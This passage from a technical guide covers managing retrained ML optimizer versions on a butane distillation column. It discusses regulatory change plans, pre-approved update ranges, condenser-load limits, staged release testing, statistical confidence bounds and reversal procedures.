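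Plants could still copy several of its features. A plan may cover both updates that software installs by itself and updates that need a person's decision, so approving a range in advance doesn't commit a site to automatic release. The law also lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify the agency when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan, so a long series of permitted updates can't change the standard for the next device.

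### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, paragraph 4 of the Act's *Article 43* does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

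It is unclear whether weekly retraining counts as continuing to learn. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains the term as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a self-adjusting model better than one whose weights stay fixed until an engineer releases new ones. The distinction may not matter much, because Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. However, Schnurr says that routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind needs clarifying, and that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the question.

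The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act. It replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4, which contains this exception. It also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their providers' duties, so the exception has little to apply to until those rules take effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

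Most process plants will probably be outside it even after those dates. A plant optimizer could be high-risk if it were a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. The 2026 regulation excludes programs used solely for performance optimization unrelated to safety, but not those whose failure would endanger health and safety. The column's optimizer might therefore qualify as a safety component, since a bad version can overload the condenser. But it would probably still not be high-risk, because the column doesn't supply a public gas network, and an optimizer that the site added later is probably not part of the pressure vessel that the manufacturer submitted for assessment.

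The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as narrow, and the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which draw on draft guidelines, support this. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a program that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is not, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A district heating company that lets a learned optimizer set boiler pressures should get legal advice.

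The butane column's site could copy the approach in both laws, but neither gives it permission to approve a range of updates in advance. On a US site, that permission would have to come from the MOC procedure. The reviewers would authorise the range as a change in its own right and add it to the optimizer's design specification. A version inside the range could then count as a replacement in kind. OSHA doesn't appear to have ruled on such an arrangement, so the site should keep enough evidence to defend it.

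### A range for the example column

Suppose the MOC reviewers examine one version thoroughly in March and authorise it as the baseline. They could approve the following range around it.

| Part of the range | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New weights from the Sunday retraining job, trained on the last 90 days of data |
| Limits in every test condition | Condenser load at most 0.5 t/h above or 1.0 t/h below the baseline's, and at least 0.5 t/h below the condenser's capacity; preheat within 5 °C of the baseline's |
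| Exclusions | New or removed inputs; changes to the reward, including prices; wider setpoint limits; a different plant simulator; changes to the tests, the pass marks or who approves releases |
| Required tests | 200 fixed simulated days, including fouled tubes with warm water; recorded hours from earlier summers when the cooling-water valve was fully open; a check of the predicted effect of steam against the latest test moves; a product-purity check; all of these on the converted file that the plant's server will run |
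| Evidence kept | Weights, test report, dates of the training data, hours excluded from it, the capacity figure used, the engineer's decision and reasons |
| Expiry | After three months or at the next turnaround, whichever comes first |
| Events that suspend the range | A high-pressure alarm; work on the condenser; retuning of the pressure loop; a new type of feed; a failed calibration of any sensor the optimizer reads; an operator switching the optimizer off because of pressure |

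The version that caused the August alarm would have failed all three limits. Its load was 1.4 above the condenser's capacity and 1.9 above the previous version's, and its preheat was 18 °C higher.

The limits allow a larger decrease in heat than increase, because a fouling condenser needs versions that use less heat. If fouling raises the pressure by 0.05 bar a week at the same steam flow, the condenser is losing about 0.2 t/h of capacity a week. Versions that reduce heat to match would reach the lower limit after five weeks, when the column has changed enough to justify another review. Too little heat leaves butane in the pentane, so if the product would fail the purity check sooner, that check has to set the minimum heat instead.

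The capacity figure needs regular updating. With the valve fully open, the earlier pressure model gives it as

$$C=L-\frac{p-4.2}{0.25},$$

so a pressure of 4.5 bar at a load of 12.6 means a capacity of 11.4. At the same rate of fouling, the margin of 0.5 lasts two and a half weeks. The control engineers should therefore estimate the capacity every week, and they can do so directly only on days when the valve opens fully.

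The exclusions cover more than the model because people can change its effects without changing the model itself. In Schnurr's example, a program ranks job applicants and the personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. A data scientist who relaxes a pass mark on the column may change the risks in a similar way.

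The FDA recommends testing on data from sites that did not supply the training data. The column has no sister site, so the data scientists have to set aside some past hours of operating data and never use them for retraining. Those hours are a weaker test than data from another site would be, because they reflect the same instruments and operator habits as the training data.

The process engineer may put a version inside the range into service but doesn't have to, and should wait if, for example, a cooling-water pump is out for repair. Suspending the range has to be a separate action from suspending the optimizer. Suspending only the range stops new promotions but leaves the current version running. That is reasonable after a failed calibration of a minor sensor, but dangerous after a crew has plugged condenser tubes. After condenser work, the optimizer also has to stay off, and the next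 version needs an individual review. If the work is planned, the reviewers can begin that review before the crew starts, so that the operators don't have to run the column by hand for three weeks.

### Two safe setpoints that overload the condenser together

A simpler range would use the limits that the DCS already enforces, 8 to 12 t/h for the steam and 60 to 90 °C for the preheat. Suppose the condenser can take a load of 12. An engineer could then raise the steam to 12 t/h without trouble while keeping the preheat at 60 °C, or raise the preheat to 90 °C while keeping the steam at 10.5 t/h, the most the condenser can handle at that temperature. Each setpoint would pass a test up to its maximum, but both maximums together give the load of 13.5 calculated earlier, which raises the pressure to almost 4.6 bar, above the alarm.

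The safe combinations lie below a line from 12 t/h at 60 °C to 10.5 t/h at 90 °C, and 19% of the combinations that the simpler range permits lie above it. On a hot August afternoon, when the capacity is 11.2, the unsafe share rises to 39%. An optimizer whose reward favours yield is more likely than chance to choose an unsafe combination, because yield tends to rise with heat.

Capping the steam at 10.5 t/h whatever the preheat would prevent the overload, but it would also forbid 23% of the safe combinations, including 12 t/h with a cool feed. A limit on the sum is better:

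$$S+0.05\,(T-60)\le C-0.5 .$$

The release tests can check it only in the conditions they include, so the DCS should enforce it while the optimizer runs. The baseline limits are still needed. A version could replace 1 t/h of steam with 20 °C of preheat without changing the load, and the column would then run in a way the reviewers had never considered. Because that change exceeds the 5 °C limit on preheat, the version would go to them for review.

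A permitted change can also interact with systems beyond the column. Schnurr describes an invented hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's vendor improves it for elderly patients, under a change plan declared in advance. The ward program may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because the risk scores no longer mean what they did when it was tested. Similarly, the column's preheater uses waste heat from a neighbouring unit. If that unit has its own optimizer, which has learned how much heat the preheater usually takes, a permitted change on the column could disrupt it. The reviewers should therefore ask what else depends on the optimizer's choices, and include it in the tests.

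### Ten small steps

A range can also fail by measuring each version against the wrong predecessor. Suppose it lets every new version use up to 2% more steam than the version before. After ten updates, the steam has risen by

$$1.02^{10}-1\approx 22\%.$$

If the baseline uses 9.5 t/h on hot afternoons with the feed at 80 °C, the tenth version uses 11.6 t/h, and the condenser load rises from 10.5 to 12.6. A condenser with a capacity of 11.2 is overloaded from the fourth update onwards, even though no single update broke the rule. If the limit were measured from the baseline, the third version would already fail, because its load is 0.58 above the baseline's.

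If the steps went up and down at random, ten of them would typically move the steam by only about 6%. On this column, a job that picks the candidate with the highest simulated yield pushes all the steps the same way, so they add up.

Liveline's fixed minimum scores should stop a gradual decline in whatever they measure. Its penalty on unfamiliar setpoints is a weaker safeguard, because if past production includes runs under earlier policies, those runs change which setpoints count as familiar.

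Renewals can bring the problem back more slowly. If the reviewers adopt the latest version as the new baseline every three months, the load can rise by 0.5 each time and by 2.0 in a year, more than the jump in August. At each renewal they should check the total change since the first baseline and the physical reason for it. A larger condenser would be a good reason, but it isn't enough that the last version ran without trouble, since it may have run through a cool spring.

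The limit based on the condenser's capacity doesn't move with the baseline, so it also catches slow changes, but only if the capacity estimate is right. The baseline limit compares the outputs of two programs under the same conditions, so it still works when that estimate is wrong.

### The case for and against

Advance approval lets reviewers spend their time where it is most useful. For the column, they would review about four ranges a year instead of 52 versions, plus any version that fell outside the approved ranges. They would also have to write down what the optimizer may do to the condenser, which a site that reviews versions one by one can avoid doing for years. A version that suits a fouled condenser could be in service on Monday instead of three weeks later.

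Approving a range in advance saves less review work where each model changes rarely. Liveline's figures average 2.5 successful updates per quarter for each pair or product. If each had its own range with a quarterly renewal, reviewers would still face 200 renewals a quarter instead of 500 updates, or 20 instead of 50. A shared range would save more work, but Gu and colleagues found that retraining thresholds that suited one plant could be too sensitive or too lenient at another, because of differences in equipment age, materials and surroundings. The limits of a range would probably have the same problem.

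The most serious objection is that one mistake in the range affects every version until somebody notices. If the plant simulator overestimates the condenser's capacity, 13 versions in a row could pass the same faulty test. People reviewing each version separately might rely on that simulator too, but each review would give them another chance to ask whether it is still right. The suspension events only partly make up for this, because most of them require something visible to happen first.

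Whoever defines the range also has a reason to make it wide. Schnurr notes that providers under the AI Act can choose strategically how broadly to define their initial assessment, since a broad one spares them later work. In the FDA's scheme, a regulator outside the company reviews the plan, but an MOC review usually takes place within the company, where the process engineer has a production target and the reviewers may be colleagues. Adding a reviewer from another site, or a safety engineer with no stake in the column's output, would help.

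Before relying on a range, the site can check which of the past year's versions fall within it. Suppose 40 of the 52 do, and none of those 40 overloaded the condenser. Even if the versions were independent, the true rate of bad versions within the range could still be as high as 7%, which could mean nearly one per quarter at up to 13 releases a quarter.

For this column, a narrow range is worth approving once test moves have confirmed that the plant simulator predicts the effect of steam roughly correctly on hot afternoons. Until then, a few individually reviewed versions a year are safer, even though each will be somewhat out of date. The reviewers could also approve the range for the cool months only, when the condenser has spare capacity and a mistake in the limits would probably waste some butane or steam before it affected the pressure.

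## Testing, releasing, watching and reversing an update

Until the column has an approved range, the site releases only a few new versions a year, each with its own MOC review. Suppose the retraining job trains one of them on the first Sunday in May. On a warm afternoon the condenser can take a load of 12.4, and fouling lowers that limit by 0.05 a week. On such afternoons the running version uses 10.8 t/h of steam and a 76 °C feed, which puts a load of 11.6 on the condenser. In about six weeks, that will leave a margin of less than 0.5. The new version uses 10.4 t/h of steam and a 72 °C feed, which lowers the load to 11.0. This protects the condenser but may leave butane in the pentane, so the site has to test for both hazards as part of the release.

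### Six stages of a release

| Stage | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Who decides | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on past data (1 day) | Invalid setpoints; large differences from the running version | How the column would have answered different moves | Data scientists | A setpoint outside the limits, or a difference in load that nobody can explain |
| Plant simulator (2 days) | Responses to new moves; rare combinations, such as a failed pump on a hot day | Whatever the simulator gets wrong | Process engineer | A load less than 0.5 below capacity, or impure product, on any simulated day |
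| Shadow running (3 weeks) | Missing inputs, a slow server, poor predictions on live data | The effects of the version's own moves | Process engineer, once the MOC reviewers have authorised the later stages | Pressure predictions that are off by more than 0.05 bar |
| Operator-entered suggestions (1 week) | The effects of moves that operators accept | The effects of moves they refuse; behaviour at a five-minute pace | Process engineer; operators for each move | A refusal for a safety reason |
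| Direct control within narrow limits (1 week) | How the version responds to the results of its own moves | Behaviour beyond the limits | Process engineer | An operator switching it off because of pressure or purity; a failed rehearsal of the reversal |
| Full limits (watch period) | Behaviour in the weather and feeds that occur | Behaviour in conditions that don't occur | Process engineer | Any of the conditions for reversal |

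The first five stages take about five and a half weeks because the MOC review runs alongside shadow running, and that is soon enough for this condenser. If its capacity were falling by 0.2 a week, as in the earlier fouling example, it would be about 11.3 when the new version took over, only 0.3 above that version's load. The site would then have to shorten the stages or lower the steam and preheat limits while it waited. A version inside a pre-approved range could skip the operator-entered stage and run in shadow for days instead of weeks.

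In the backtest, the new version reads 90 days of recorded inputs and produces 25,920 pairs of setpoints. The archive shows how pure the pentane was at a load of 11.6, but not how pure it would have been at 11.0. Off-policy evaluation tries to fill this gap by estimating a new policy's results from data that an old policy produced. Bloor and colleagues give the basic formula:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}G_m\prod_t\frac{\pi(u_t^m\mid x_t^m)}{\pi_\beta(u_t^m\mid x_t^m)} .$$

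Importance sampling multiplies the result $G_m$ of each recorded episode by how likely the new policy $\pi$ was to make the same moves, relative to the old policy $\pi_\beta$. But most industrial controllers are deterministic. The new version would never have chosen 10.8 t/h on a warm afternoon, so every day with such an afternoon gets a weight of zero. Adding some randomness wouldn't help much. If the new version were 90% as likely as the old one to make each recorded move, a day of 288 moves would get a weight of about $10^{-13}$. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed, but the condenser has changed.

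The plant simulator does respond to the new moves. CISA and its partner agencies advise starting with simple tests, which are quick to repeat, and then using more realistic non-production equipment. For the column, this could mean running the converted file on a spare server connected to a copy of the DCS logic.

The number of simulated days needed depends on which conditions they cover. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use simulated trials to decide whether to approve a controller, reject it or continue testing. They point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but very different confidence. If every true success rate is equally plausible before testing, the probability that the true rate exceeds $r$ after $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $1-r^{\,n+1}$. For $r=95\%$,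 that is 43% after 10 trials and more than 99.99% after 200. But if only 40 of the column's 200 simulated days have fouled tubes and warm water, the probability for those days is 88%, which leaves a 12% chance that the version fails on more than one such day in 20.

This arithmetic also requires test days that played no part in choosing the version. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* states the same requirement for its 2026 statistical test, in which the policy is fixed before the test episodes are drawn. Because the retraining job picks the best of ten candidates, the data scientists should generate new test days after it has chosen one.

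Shadow running uses live inputs, but these still reflect the old version's choices. Suppose that every five minutes the new version tends to ask for 0.1 t/h more steam than the column is using. In shadow running, these requests don't change the steam flow, so the log contains only small disagreements. In control, they would raise the flow by 1.2 t/h within an hour.

When operators type in the suggestions, as they did for six months at the ENEOS column, the plant responds to the new version's moves for the first time. When they refuse a suggestion because the move worries them, there is no record of how the plant would have responded to it. The site should at least record their reasons for refusing.

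In the fifth stage, the old version keeps running in shadow, and the DCS holds the new one within 0.2 t/h and 2 °C of the old one's setpoints. With both setpoints at their upper limits, the load is 11.9, below the condenser's capacity, which has fallen to about 12.1. On warm afternoons the new version calculates setpoints 0.4 t/h and 4 °C below the old one's, so the DCS will hold it at both lower limits and the column will undergo only half the planned change. A good purity result from this stage therefore doesn't show that the full change is acceptable. The engineer should widen the limits in steps and check the product analyser after each step.

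### What trouble-free hours prove

Suppose the version then runs at full limits for 30 days without a pressure alarm. If alarms occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

At this level of confidence, the month's 720 hours rule out only versions that would set off an alarm more often than once every 240 hours, or ten days.

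The 840 hours of the ENEOS trial rule out only event rates above one per 280 hours (about 12 days). Four years, or about 35,000 hours, rule out rates above one per 11,700 hours (about 16 months). That is useful evidence about events such as manual takeovers, but not about a ruptured vessel. A plant would have to run for 30,000 years without a rupture to show this way that ruptures happen less than once in 10,000 years.

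The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If only 36 of the column's 720 hours fell on warm afternoons, and overloads happen only then, the record rules out only rates above one overload per 12 warm-afternoon hours. The ENEOS trial took place in winter, so it gives no bound for summer. A watch period should therefore end only after the column has run through enough difficult conditions, however many weeks that takes. The site can also count hours with the cooling-water valve fully open, which are much more common than alarms and so provide evidence sooner.

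### Why a new version can't inherit the record

The $\lambda$ in the formula is the rate for one version in one plant. A version with new weights may have a different rate, which the old version's operating hours don't measure. If engineers changed the ENEOS model during its four years, as Yokogawa's customer story indicates, no single version has a 35,000-hour record. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) notes that under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use.

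They consider this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. Engineers have long used experience with older mechanical systems to assess new ones, though Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that software makes this harder. The question is what evidence would justify partial credit.

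Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, analyse a favourable case. An assessor believes with probability $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. If the old version has a very long trouble-free record and the new one has completed $n$ trouble-free trials of its own, the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure probability is at most $p$ is at least

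$$c=\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a stricter target that the developers were trying to meet. Before the new version has any record ($n=0$), $c$ equals $\varphi$, so even an endless record for the old version guarantees no more than that. Treat each hour as a trial, with $\varphi=0.9$, $p=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The new version then starts at 90%, and 840 trouble-free hours raise this to 95%. Without any credit, the $3/n$ rule would require about 3,000 hours for the same $p$, although the two kinds of confidence aren't strictly comparable.

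Justifying $\varphi$ is the difficult part. Salako and colleagues' examples of how to do so include fixing known defects and adding an independent monitor that can trigger the safe action. With such a monitor, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. A DCS limit on the column's total load would help justify $\varphi$ in this way for high pressure, but not for butane in the pentane, because the limit sometimes reduces the heat.

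No such argument supports Sunday's retraining. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve performance doesn't necessarily improve safety. The site could estimate $\varphi$ from its own history. But even if 19 of the last 20 versions were no worse than their predecessors, the true share could be below 80%.

With a weaker claim of improvement, a good record for the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. In one example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, the assessor knows only that systems built like the new one are usually better than systems built like the old one. Trouble-free operation of the old system then raises confidence in the new one up to about 500 million trials, after which further trouble-free operation lowers it. This happens because the claim allows for the new system to be bad precisely when the old one is excellent,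 and a very long trouble-free record is evidence that the old one is excellent.

### Certifying a version before release

A new version starts with little or no track record, so researchers have looked for ways to certify it before release. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to a plant's needs. Users first write a "deployment contract" that specifies how often each operating condition occurs, the highest acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$ (here 5%), an error level $\alpha$ (10%), and a conventional controller to fall back on.

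The method then searches for conditions in which the trained policy fails. Each simulated run gets a score from the share of time outside the limits, the severity of the worst outcomes and the recovery time, and a score below $h=0.8$ is a failure. A statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ for untried conditions $x$, with uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next run uses the conditions with the highest value of

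$$a(x)=-|\mu(x)-h|+\beta\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The runs therefore concentrate near the boundary between success and failure, where one more result is most likely to change the decision.

A small neural network estimates the policy's failure probability, $\hat p$, from a summary of this search. To correct for the network's errors, Jang and colleagues apply it to 500 other policies and measure how often each fails in fresh simulations. Each policy gets the score $\max(0,\,y-\hat p)$, where $y$ is 1 if its measured failure rate exceeds 5% and 0 otherwise. The correction $q$ is a value that no more than about 10% of the scores exceed. The method deploys the new policy if $\hat p+q\le\varepsilon$, rejects it if $\hat p>\varepsilon$, and otherwise abstains, which leaves the conventional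 controller in control.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%. The search took about 152 simulated runs, roughly half as many as most of the other search methods.

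The guarantee is only that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. If the method deployed half of all policies, up to a fifth of the deployed policies could be unsafe. Safe policies all score zero, so if fewer than about 50 of the 500 are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the correction does nothing.

"Safe" is also a loose term here, since a policy may count as safe and still fail in up to 5% of scenarios. A run that spends 10% of its time outside the limits, which on the paper machine are for the paper's weight and moisture, can still pass with a score of 0.85. A site using the method for the butane column should count any run that overloads the condenser as a failure.

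The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version, which needs its own search. The old calibration remains valid only if the new version could have come from the same process as the 500 calibration policies. Jang and colleagues list selection bias and changing training conditions as violations of this condition. The column's retraining job has both, because it picks the best of ten candidates and its data change every week.

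The guarantee also does not hold when the plant changes in ways the contract does not cover. The share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Continual recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the method with simulator checks, recalibration and shadow running.

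Other certificates differ in whether they still hold after retraining. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a method that checks a mathematical stability condition after training, with the weights fixed, so the check has to be repeated for every version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates a region of weights within which every version keeps a chosen property, and moves any update that falls outside back into the region. This guarantee covers retraining, but only for the data distribution used to calculate the region. It also applies to an average, so a version could meet it and still perform badly on a few hot afternoons. The paper tests the method on classifying images and text.

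A plant change doesn't always require retraining. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, an October 2026 paper on networks of connected controllers, gives a stability guarantee that can still hold after certain changes to the network if engineers recalculate some parameters. However, the guarantee applies to the nominal system, and a column can be stable at a pressure that is too high.

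A check outside the model can stay in place when the weights change. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested one on a simulated column where a large language model proposes purity targets every five minutes. Before a target takes effect, a program copies the column's state, simulates the next 30 minutes and tests the result against nine limits. If the simulation breaks a limit, the program keeps the last accepted target and logs the margins. At one operating point, the worst run's accumulated control error fell from 11.5 to 0.77. But in a larger test, 534 of 590 interventions occurred because the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so even good targets had no margin. The copy also obeyed the same equations as the simulated column, an advantage no real plant has.

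The same check might not have prevented the August alarm on the butane column. At 11:00 the load was 12.6 and the capacity 12.8, so a 30-minute simulation at a constant water temperature would have shown no problem. Later, the last accepted setpoints were themselves overloading the condenser. Requiring 0.5 of spare capacity would have blocked the new setpoints that morning, if the capacity figure was right.

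### Reversing an update

Operators, control engineers and managers can each suspend the optimizer immediately, but only the process engineer can restore the previous version. The site should name a deputy with the same authority for nights and weekends.

A program can also start the fallback. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control when outputs become unsafe or performance is too poor. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) proposes switching to a trusted controller for a fixed number of steps whenever the learned controller's command differs too much from the trusted one's. The fixed period prevents the column from switching back and forth every few minutes. The program could compare the new version's load with that of the old version running in shadow. The threshold must exceed the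 intended difference of 0.6, so 1.0 would be reasonable. The August version, with a difference of 1.9, would have triggered the fallback.

Switching off the optimizer takes seconds but doesn't by itself reduce the heat, because the DCS keeps the last setpoints until someone changes them. If the operators had only suspended the optimizer at 14:45 in August, the load would have stayed at 12.6 and the pressure would have kept rising. Operators also need a card with default setpoints for each feed, for example 9.5 t/h and 70 °C, which is a load of 10.0.

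The opposite problem is a sudden jump when another controller takes over, and control engineers call the remedy bumpless transfer. *Adaptive Control* explains how to load the current output into the incoming controller's memory so that it starts from there. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* describes a 2019 method in which controllers calculate changes to the output instead of its absolute value, so engineers can switch between them without a jump even while the process is moving.

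On the column, the restored version should start from the current setpoints and move toward its own by at most 0.1 t/h and 1 °C every five minutes. Returning from 10.4 t/h and 72 °C to 10.8 t/h and 76 °C then takes about 20 minutes. Both setpoints must move together, and operators must be able to reduce the heat faster when pressure is rising. Resuming the optimizer after a fallback needs the same gradual transition, since *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* found that this switch can be abrupt too.

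The control-room display should show operators which version of the optimizer is running or that none is, who ordered the change and why, and where the setpoints are heading. It should also list what to watch, who may resume the optimizer and what that person must check first. Operators at Yokkaichi weren't sure they were allowed to switch the model off, so the display should state that they don't need permission to do so.

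### The old version or plain DCS control

Restoring the old version spares the operators from choosing setpoints, but it isn't always the better fallback.

| Situation | Better fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new version performs badly and the column hasn't changed | Old version | Its operating record still applies |
| The column has been through a turnaround, or a crew has plugged tubes | Plain DCS control | The old weights may not fit the changed equipment |
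| A sensor that both versions use has failed | Plain DCS control | The old version would receive the same false reading |
| The pressure is rising and nobody knows why | Plain DCS control, with less heat | Operators can act at once and investigate later |
| One operator is on shift during a feed change, and the column hasn't changed | Old version, if the deputy agrees | Choosing setpoints by hand may take too much of the operator's attention |

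Plain DCS control can also be unsafe after a turnaround. The default setpoints on the operators' card may be as outdated as the old weights, but an engineer can check and correct them in minutes. The loops may also need retuning. Running without an optimizer for long can be expensive. In one simulation in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, using only the fallback raised the cost by about half.

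### A one-page record for each update

The record brings together what the next person will need, possibly at night and in a hurry. For the May version, a month after it reached full limits, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 18, with its settings file; replaces version 2 |
| Data period | 2 February to 2 May, less 60 hours with a failed feed thermometer |
| Reason | Fouling; by mid-June, version 2 would leave the condenser less than 0.5 to spare |
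| Physical assumptions | All condenser tubes in use; pressure-loop tuning unchanged |
| Tests | Backtest on 25,920 pairs; 200 new simulated days, 40 of them with fouled tubes and warm water; three weeks in shadow; a week of operator-entered suggestions; a week within narrow limits; one rehearsed reversal |
| Approver | Process engineer's name and date; MOC request number |
| Watch period | From 11 June, for at least 30 days and 100 warm-afternoon hours |
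| Conditions for reversal | Pressure above 4.4 bar for ten minutes; cooling-water valve fully open for an hour; two impure product samples in a row; an operator's judgement |
| Fallback | Version 2 if the column hasn't changed since that version last ran; otherwise plain DCS control with the default setpoints |
| Actual field behaviour, 11 July | 720 hours without an alarm, 36 of them on warm afternoons; load 11.1 on those afternoons, against a predicted 11.0; two suspensions by operators, both because of butane in the pentane on butane-rich feed; watch period continues |

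The data scientists should fill in the last entry from DCS records and shift logs, then send it to the process engineer and the MOC reviewers. The two suspensions deserve a closer look even though the pressure was fine, because they suggest the new version may supply too little heat for one kind of feed. The release program should block the next version until this entry is filled in.
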